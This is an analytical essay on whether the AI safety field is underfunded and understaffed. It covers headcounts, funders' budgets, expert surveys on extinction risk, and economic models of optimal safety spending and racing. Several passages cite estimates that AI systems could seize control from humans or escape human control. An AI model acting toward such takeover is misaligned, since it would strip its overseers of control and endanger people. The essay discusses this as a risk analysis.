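# Is the AI safety field too small for what is at stake?

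## What "too small" means and how large the field is

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some work on technical problems, such as getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend (alignment) or finding out what happens inside it (interpretability). Others draft rules for governments or do advocacy. Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

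People who work in AI safety often call the field too small. They usually point out that many AI researchers put the probability of a catastrophe at several percent or more, and that in 2025 only about a thousand people were working full time to prevent one. Critics think the subject already gets more money and attention than it merits. The two sides disagree partly because "too small" can mean at least three things.

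### Three claims in one phrase

"Too small" can mean that the field is small relative to the stakes. Anyone who thinks AI might end human civilisation will find a thousand people a startlingly low number. But a donor deciding whether to fund one more researcher needs to know how far the extra work would lower the probability of disaster, and that doesn't follow from the stakes alone. If nothing can reduce an enormous danger for now, more spending on it achieves nothing, and a 1% risk that a modest programme could halve should be funded first. The size of the probability only limits how much it can be reduced, since nobody can take ten percentage points off a 5% risk.

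Other people compare the field with capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called investment in safety roles something like "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. The contrast is real, but there is no benchmark for what the ratio should be. Training a leading model takes data centres full of chips, while much safety research takes a few people and a modest amount of computing. Similarly, no city employs as many fire inspectors as builders. A very lopsided ratio does make it more likely that some cheap and useful safety work remains undone, but it cannot show how much.

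Calling the AI safety field too small helps people decide what to do only if it means that the next dollar would still achieve more there than in its best alternative use. The good done by the next dollar or the next person is the marginal return, which can differ greatly from the average return on everything spent so far. If the ten best research teams already have all the money they can use, the next grant may achieve little even if the field's record is excellent. Conversely, the next grant may achieve a lot in a field with a poor record if the field has just found its first promising method. High stakes and a small field are both evidence of a high marginal return, though neither is enough to establish one. High stakes make each reduction in risk worth more, and a small field has probably not used up its best ideas. The importance, tractability, neglectedness framework that many funders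 use rests on this reasoning.

People often make these claims together. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), argues that efforts to reduce the risks "remain profoundly underfunded" and that new philanthropic funders would have an unusually high impact if they entered now. The first claim compares the effort with the danger and the second concerns the effect of the next dollar, so a reader could accept either without the other. Coefficient Giving sees more grant proposals than anyone else, which gives it good grounds for a view on what additional money would achieve, but it is also trying to recruit other donors.

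Any claim about the next dollar also needs an amount and a period. Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money a field can use in a given period before its marginal return falls below a set bar. Someone can believe that the field would make good use of another $50 million this year but that another $5 billion would mostly go to waste. At a meeting of AI safety leaders in early 2026, those present broadly agreed that talent, rather than money, was the binding constraint. If they were right, the field may have too few people even though more funding would not quickly add them.

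### People

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one). About 600 did technical work and about 500 did other work, chiefly policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 had been 300 in technical work and 100 in other work.

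McAleese fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% a year for non-technical staff. His estimate of non-technical staff rose from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, which is much faster than 30% a year, and some of the increase may come from a longer list of organisations. Groups that already existed in 2021 account for roughly half of the non-technical staff he lists for 2025, so either they hired very quickly or the 2022 estimate missed many of their people.

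McAleese made the count by searching for organisations with an AI research tool, visiting their websites, and guessing what share of each one's staff worked on AI safety. Readers in the field thought some of his figures were too low and others too high. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks from very advanced AI, although McAleese had counted 25 full-time staff there. His definition of the field also includes staff at public bodies. He counted around 135 of the 1,100 at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

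The total already includes about 110 people at four large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and about 180 in university groups and centres, so adding company and academic staff to it would count them twice. Without these two groups, the total is roughly 810. The reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that including academics who do safety research without calling it that would raise the total, but nobody has measured by how much.

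OpenAI alone employed nearly three times as many people in 2025 as McAleese found in the whole AI safety field. It had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Many of those people sell, support or administer products rather than build models, and a few belong to the safety field, so the total overstates how many work on capabilities.

If his growth rates held for another year, the field would reach nearly 1,400 people by September 2026. A newer count exists but is not yet public. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor describes spending several weeks in spring 2026 listing every AI safety organisation with its headcount and yearly spending. The work was for MATS, which runs a fellowship where newcomers do safety research under a mentor. MATS owns the results, and the contractor expected it to publish them later in the year.

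The notes show why such counts are imprecise. One person was listed in a senior position at four organisations, because early funders of the field often joined the boards or leadership of the groups they had funded. One charity administers grants for Coefficient Giving and pays the expenses of 26 research groups, so its budget overlaps with theirs, and it also works on dangers unrelated to AI. A programme for young researchers spends somewhere between 10% and 25% of its effort on AI. The count omits the contractor, who was paid for many hours of work on the field. Given these errors, "between one and two thousand people" is about as precise as the evidence allows for late 2026, and a looser definition of safety work could raise the figure.

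### Money

Donors pay for much of the work done outside companies and governments. As of November 1, 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a grantmaker, listed what each main funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Many of the figures were best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
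| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

On these figures, giving more than tripled in a year, but the sum for 2026 is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, because funders on the list give to one another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its budget for catastrophic risks of every kind, and the grants that Manifund had itemised by November total only about $530 million, including one that covers two years. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also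 includes biological defence and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants.

Grants also differ from spending because an organisation may spend a large grant over several years. In 2026, safety nonprofits were spending partly from the previous year's $570 million and partly from new grants. A reasonable estimate of their spending that year is therefore about $1 billion, though it is inferred from grants rather than taken from their accounts. Further growth is likely because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

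The money looks surprisingly large for the headcount. Without the large developers and the public bodies, McAleese's total for 2025 falls to about 850 people, and $570 million comes to more than $650,000 per person, which salaries alone cannot explain. Some of the money pays for computing, fellows' stipends, or work in later years, and some probably pays people the headcount missed.

These sums exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their institutes. A single decision about what counts as safety can also change the total by more than everything else in it. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $3 billion in two years. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it has an estimated 50 employees, and its whole public output appears to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants.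 McAleese, who was not counting money, left it out. In a count of funding, the $3 billion would be several times the total of all 2025 grants, and outsiders could not tell how much safety research it had paid for.

### Estimates of the danger

Whether the field is small relative to the stakes depends on how likely a catastrophe is. No one can measure that, so writers rely on estimates from informed people, which vary depending on who is asked.

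The largest survey here covers AI researchers in general. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the median respondent gave human extinction or a similarly bad outcome a probability of 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was between 15 and 20%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Both figures are correct, so advocates and critics can each cite the one that suits them.

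Leaders of the safety field give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security asked attendees before the event to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

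Selection explains at least part of the difference. People who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of preventing it, and the few who do are seldom invited to summits about it. Researchers who worry mainly about the present harms of AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and belong to a separate community. One critic from within the field complained that the organisers had drawn on a single cluster of opinion, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The leaders may still be right, since they have spent longer on the question than most AI researchers, but their median does not represent expert opinion as a whole.

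The two surveys also asked different questions. The summit question did not mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or a pandemic. The term "disempowerment" also caused difficulty. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, has put the chance that AI systems seize control from humans within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that such a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies a roughly 9% chance of a takeover that causes extinction. A journalist could therefore report his estimate as 35% or 9%, depending on which outcome they asked about.

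Statements by individuals reach far more people than surveys do. On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company to protest the race to build superintelligence, and his post had tens of millions of views, as Smith recounts. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the number alone suggests because it covers a shorter period than the surveys do and a narrower outcome than the summit's question. He has a close view of the technology, but the estimate is one person's opinion, and it spread because it was frightening.

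Estimates varied even more widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Critics see such a wide spread as a reason to give these numbers little weight. For those who do use them, the median of 5 to 10% among AI researchers has the advantage that the respondents were not chosen for their concern about the danger. However, it dates from 2023, before the far more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

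## From the probability of catastrophe to a level of spending

To turn the probability of a catastrophe into a budget, economists put a money value on the lives at stake, then estimate how many of those lives a given sum would save in expectation. They have good data for valuing lives but almost none for estimating how many the spending would save.

### The value of a statistical life

US agencies weigh road-safety rules and pollution limits using a figure called the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and is not the price of any particular person's life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who each say how much they would pay to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. With that reduction, the group can expect one fewer death.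 If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total, and that is the value of a statistical life.

Economists can also infer the figure from behaviour, such as what people pay for smoke alarms or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which adjusts for changes in prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Most writers on AI risk use a round $10 million.

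At $10 million per life, cutting a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to that person. For 340 million Americans, this comes to $3.4 trillion, or about $4.8 trillion at the Department of Transportation's current figure. These sums are the most the reduction would be worth, not estimates of its cost. By the same arithmetic, spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers every American's risk of death by about 3 in 10 million. If the AI safety field spends about $1 billion in 2026 and AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the field only has to remove one part in 170,000 of that risk to break even.

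The bar is very low, which is why this kind of calculation so often favours more spending. But the method is less reliable here than in road safety. The evidence on what people will pay concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and scaling it up to a 10% risk gives $1 million per person, which most people do not have. Governments also don't always accept the method when the benefits are uncertain. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, on the grounds that its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Estimates of deaths from AI are far more uncertain than those.

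Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), applied the method to a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimated that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assumed that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At a low value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost.

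AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that package, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The calculation therefore supports preparing for catastrophes in general more than it supports any particular budget for AI.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what share of national income would be worth spending on AI risk alone. The model in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has one representative person who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of a period of some years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The person chooses *x* to maximise

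*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises, and *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive. The factor *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. Nobody else's life counts. At the best level of spending, giving up one more dollar of consumption costs exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth:

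*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) *βV*.

Jones rearranges this first-order condition into a product of three numbers. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%. He values a life at $10 million and divides that by yearly consumption per person, $56,000, to get about 180. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income on safety.

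Jones's full model requires the whole curve relating spending to risk. He assumes that some of the risk would remain however much people spent, and that the avoidable part shrinks exponentially as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part, cutting the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

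| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

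The optimal budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the avoidable risk, the optimum is lower than in the baseline because removing that risk takes less money.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

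Jones makes such numbers seem less outlandish by comparing them with the response to Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP when the disease threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people, and many experts put the risk from AI higher than that. The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large loss to avoid deaths, but Jones concedes that it doesn't show the loss was the right size. People in 2020 also had good reason to think that staying at home would slow the virus, whereas spending on AI safety has no comparable record.

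Jones has since recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Even this lower figure is about a hundred times what safety nonprofits probably spent in 2026.

### How much risk a dollar removes

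In the same slides, Jones works through the pandemic and the value of life, then writes: "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" Jones assumes an answer, as everyone has to, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work lowers the probability of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can count papers or test whether a technique makes a model more honest, but they would still have to guess how much the papers or the technique change the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

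The model is very sensitive to this guess. Jones shows that optimal spending falls to zero when the product of three things is below 1: the fraction of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending is a tenth as effective, the product is 0.3 and optimal spending is zero.

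The simpler three-number formula gives a different answer. If the elasticity falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the optimal share of GDP also falls tenfold, from 1.8% to about 0.18%, which is still some $56 billion a year. The answers differ because the two models assume different returns on the first dollars spent. A constant elasticity makes those dollars enormously effective, so some spending is always worthwhile. On the exponential curve, they are only slightly more effective than later dollars, so if the first dollars aren't worth spending, no amount is.

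The baseline result also has a problem with its units. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet the optimum of 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40%. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one, while it counts the value of a life in single years. If all ten years of cost are counted, the baseline optimum is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower end of the median answers from AI researchers, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. The survey figures therefore still support very large budgets, but Jones's own cautious 1% does not. If spending is also ten times less effective, the risk has to exceed roughly 32% before any spending is worthwhile.

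A donor can't learn much from any of this about the value of the next billion dollars. Jones sets effectiveness by imagining what spending an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve. Along his exponential curve, the first billion would lower a 1% risk by about 1 in 10 million. At $10 million a life, that is worth around $380 million to Americans, well short of its cost. With the constant elasticity of 0.01, a field that already spends $1 billion a year would get about $34 of benefit from each extra dollar, or $3.40 if the elasticity were ten times lower. The exponential curve and the 0.01 elasticity come from the same paper, yet the value of the next dollar differs about ninetyfold between them. The exponential curve probably understates what a small field can achieve, since people tend to try the best ideas first and returns then diminish, but this general expectation about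 research isn't enough to estimate by how much.

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they rely on judgement here. They ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible, and regard 5 in 1,000 as a better estimate. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the cautious version of their calculation would yield $65 billion of benefits for $400 billion of spending. Their more favourable version starts from 5 in 1,000, uses a higher value of life and discounts the future less. It yields about $8 trillion of benefits, which would still exceed the spending if cut tenfold. Most of the disagreement about whether the spending is worthwhile is therefore about how likely the package is to prevent a catastrophe.

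### Taking computing power from customers

AI companies could move computing power, as well as money, into safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Gan asked whether capability research or customers should get less if safety research is to get more.

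The model covers an 18-month stretch of rapid progress, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the total doubles every six months. The danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI. It rises as the systems become more capable, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers it from then on. In symbols, the danger at any moment is

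*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is the risk of simply having systems that capable in use, *k* is the risk of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

Gan took the main risk judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. A regulator then requires more safety research but caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, roughly two months' worth. If the company moves a constant share of its computing power from customers to safety, the cap allows safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8% while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose more than a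 fifth of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because in the model they give up the least valuable uses first. The probability of catastrophe falls to 58%.

Doing the safety research early works better. In the best version that Gan found, the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and is back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which brings the probability of catastrophe down to 51%. Knowledge gained at the beginning protects against almost all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when their share of the computing power is cut early, because the company has less of it then and its models are not yet very good. Capability research keeps its half throughout, so every advance arrives on its original date.

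Gan also ran the model with a full-speed probability of 25%, and the same policy lowered it to 14%. In both runs, the policy removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard (from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second), although the probabilities fall by different amounts. A starting probability of 5 or 10%, in line with the survey medians, also falls by about half.

That halving depends on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. He chose the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime in which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and Gan chose to treat it as the result of a pause. He acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. With a tenth of that productivity and the same starting risk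 of 75%, his equations lower the risk only to about 73% under the constant shift, compared with 58% before. The company would still impose the same loss on its customers.

Taking computing power for safety from capability research sometimes causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays the better models customers are waiting for. Gan finds that when the permitted loss is small, cuts to customers alone come within a point of the best mixed policy. However, if capability research takes more than about 64% of the computing power, cutting research causes the smaller loss. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to things other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below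 64%, but Gan reads the figures as a reason to fund safety by slowing capability research.

The model includes rival companies only as a deadline, and it assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system is finished. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant shift of computing power from customers to safety still leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model also assumes that the company has enough good safety researchers to use three times as much computing power.

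### Growth as a source of safety

In both Jones and Gan, safety has to come out of a given income or a given stock of chips. *Existential risk and growth* (2020), a working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, models what happens as societies get richer. As people's incomes rise, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to spend a larger share on safety. In the model, existential risk first rises with technology and later falls. Humanity may now be in a dangerous middle period, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to want to spend what safety requires. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of long-run survival by shortening that period.

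This makes the right level of spending depend on timing as well as on the size of the risk. Aschenbrenner adds that if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert. Carl Shulman has objected, in a remark quoted in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. In practice, companies and countries decide separately. A later paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), argues that standing still isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This argument is about how fast technology in general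 should advance, so it doesn't determine how much to spend on AI safety.

### Future generations

All the figures from Jones so far count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and a person who cares about them will want to spend more. Jones tried a modest version of this, adding to *V* the value of as many future lives as there are people now. Because a newborn has about twice as much life ahead as the average American, this triples the value at stake. The optimum in his baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5% of GDP, and the share of random runs with an optimum of zero falls from 33.1 to 15%. With the cost counted over all ten years, the baseline optimum rises from zero to nearly 3%.

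Counting future people can therefore determine whether spending is justified when the risk is low, but it is justified without them when the risk is 5% and spending works as well as Jones assumes. The package of government measures is also worth its cost without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years it saves would go to people already alive. Even on the cautious assumptions, those people's share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, more than the $400 billion cost.

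They also give a political reason for leaving future generations out. If the loss of all future lives is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today is justified for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would remove it. Philosophers also dispute how much the future adds to the value of reducing the risk. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common errors greatly inflate this value. An argument based on the lives of present people avoids most of that dispute, but it still needs an estimate of how much risk the money would remove. Placing more value on the future only means that safety work can be less effective and still be worthwhile.

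## Why safety work may be undersupplied, and what other fields spend

Spending on safety can fall far short of what the danger justifies even if everyone is rational and well informed. Economists expect this whenever the people who pay for something receive only a small part of its benefit.

### Who bears the cost of a catastrophe

If an AI company causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in its decisions, which economists call an externality. By the previous section's calculation, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans. For the owners of a company worth $2 trillion, the same reduction protects an expected $2 billion of share value. Managers who looked only at the share price would therefore reject a $3 billion safety project whose benefit to the public was a thousand times its cost. A company of that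 size is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

AI is an unusual case because the managers and shareholders of the companies developing it would die in an extinction too, whereas a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes this shared danger in its model of the race. The danger gives developers a selfish reason for caution, but each of them can still ignore what everyone else would lose.

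Courts correct many externalities by making companies pay damages. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Insurance is also limited. Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The law is unsettled even for smaller harms. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

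Governments answer to more people than companies do, but Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so a US government that weighed only its own citizens' lives would ignore most of the benefit of reducing a global risk. People not yet born cannot buy, vote or sue, so markets and elections give companies and governments little reason to count them.

### Knowledge that rivals can use for free

Suppose a company discovers how to tell when a model is lying and publishes the method. Every other developer can then use it without paying, and one developer's use doesn't leave less for the others. Something with both properties is a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it because whoever pays for it captures only a fraction of its value.

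*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that AI safety research may be undersupplied because it has high upfront costs and its results spill over to others. The shortage should be worst in exploratory work. Public grants are the usual remedy, but the paper also suggests compulsory insurance. If developers had to insure one another through a company they jointly owned, they would in effect be paying into a joint safety research programme. It remains unclear how much of the research AI safety needs is exploratory and how much is small improvements that companies would fund anyway.

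If the theory is right, companies will neglect research that does little for their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human judgements of their answers, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. Another 24% were about interpretability. Only two papers were about designing systems that are safe from the start, one was about building deliberately misaligned models to study, and none was specifically about dangers from AI systems interacting with each other. The researchers expected companies' incentives to work on these three areas to stay weak, so progress might be slow without outside money.

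This pattern fits the theory, but companies may also have left some areas alone because the research looked unpromising. Delaney and colleagues did not try to determine whether this was the case. They could count only published papers, and their data are more than two years old.

### The penalty for slowing down

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. To separate this pressure from the externality, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. In the model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Otherwise, finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

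When the companies race, the period of progress lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, as in Gan's earlier model. If a common rule set the research share that was best for the three companies jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. The rule leaves out everyone else's losses, so in this model racing leaves even the companies worse off.

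Most of the gap comes from the contest. If Gan removes the prize but lets each company keep ignoring its rivals' losses, more than 90% of the difference in risk disappears. The contest explains less if he first makes the companies take those losses into account, and its share averages 65% over the two orders. With a full-speed probability of 25%, the average is 44%. These shares depend on how strongly the companies respond to the prize. Gan set that response so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, but no setting achieves this for full-speed probabilities below about 12%. The decomposition therefore doesn't cover the AI researchers' median of 5 to 10%.

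On the model's assumptions, the companies undersupply delay most, and research grants don't buy delay. Even if every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, five times the baseline, the racing risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Anthropic appears to take the same view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

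### What pushes companies towards safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might damage their reputations by giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In his model, one company provides the AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm that cuts its losses from accidents can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little because it shares the gains with the firms that use its model.

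Tsoy's result covers everyday errors and expressly excludes catastrophes. Customers notice bad advice and take their business elsewhere. But a model with a small chance of escaping human control next year may be just as useful to them today as a safer one, so they have little reason to pay more for safety. Fear of scandal and lawsuits gives companies good reason to prevent harms that would lead to angry customers and a court case, but it is weakest for disasters that would leave no one able to complain or sue.

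Developers might also need safety research to get permission to sell their systems. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model appeared in the previous section, argued that society would not let anyone deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) If he is right, whoever solves alignment gains a commercial advantage. But a government can refuse permission only if it can recognise the danger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-release tests as poor predictors of how models behave in use. President Trump has also said he will not slow AI down.

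Some institutions already correct part of the shortage. Government bodies employ about an eighth of the people McAleese counted in the field. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Donors also fund research because companies won't. The economic argument gives good reason to think that companies left to themselves would do too little about catastrophic risks, but it cannot show whether companies, governments and donors together still do too little, or by how much.

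### Three hundred to one

Advocates often try to show the shortage by comparing safety work with the rest of AI. An early example, the online answer *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, put funding for AI research at about 100 times that for AI safety research, and said it seemed odd to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure that it does what it should.

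Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) compared the number of technical safety researchers with the number of machine learning researchers. He used an existing estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Because 30,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2021, he guessed that there were at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, or about 300 for every safety researcher. At OpenAI, he counted about seven people, out of some 400 employees, on the team working on how to align systems more capable than humans.

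Most of those 100,000 were probably not building frontier systems. Someone who trains a program to spot crop disease counts as a capabilities researcher in this ratio, though the work has little to do with the danger. The OpenAI ratio avoids that problem, but it compares one research team with a whole company, including its lawyers and office staff. Aschenbrenner also wrote that OpenAI would have liked to hire more alignment researchers and that few great ones existed. If so, a bigger budget would not have changed the company's ratio quickly.

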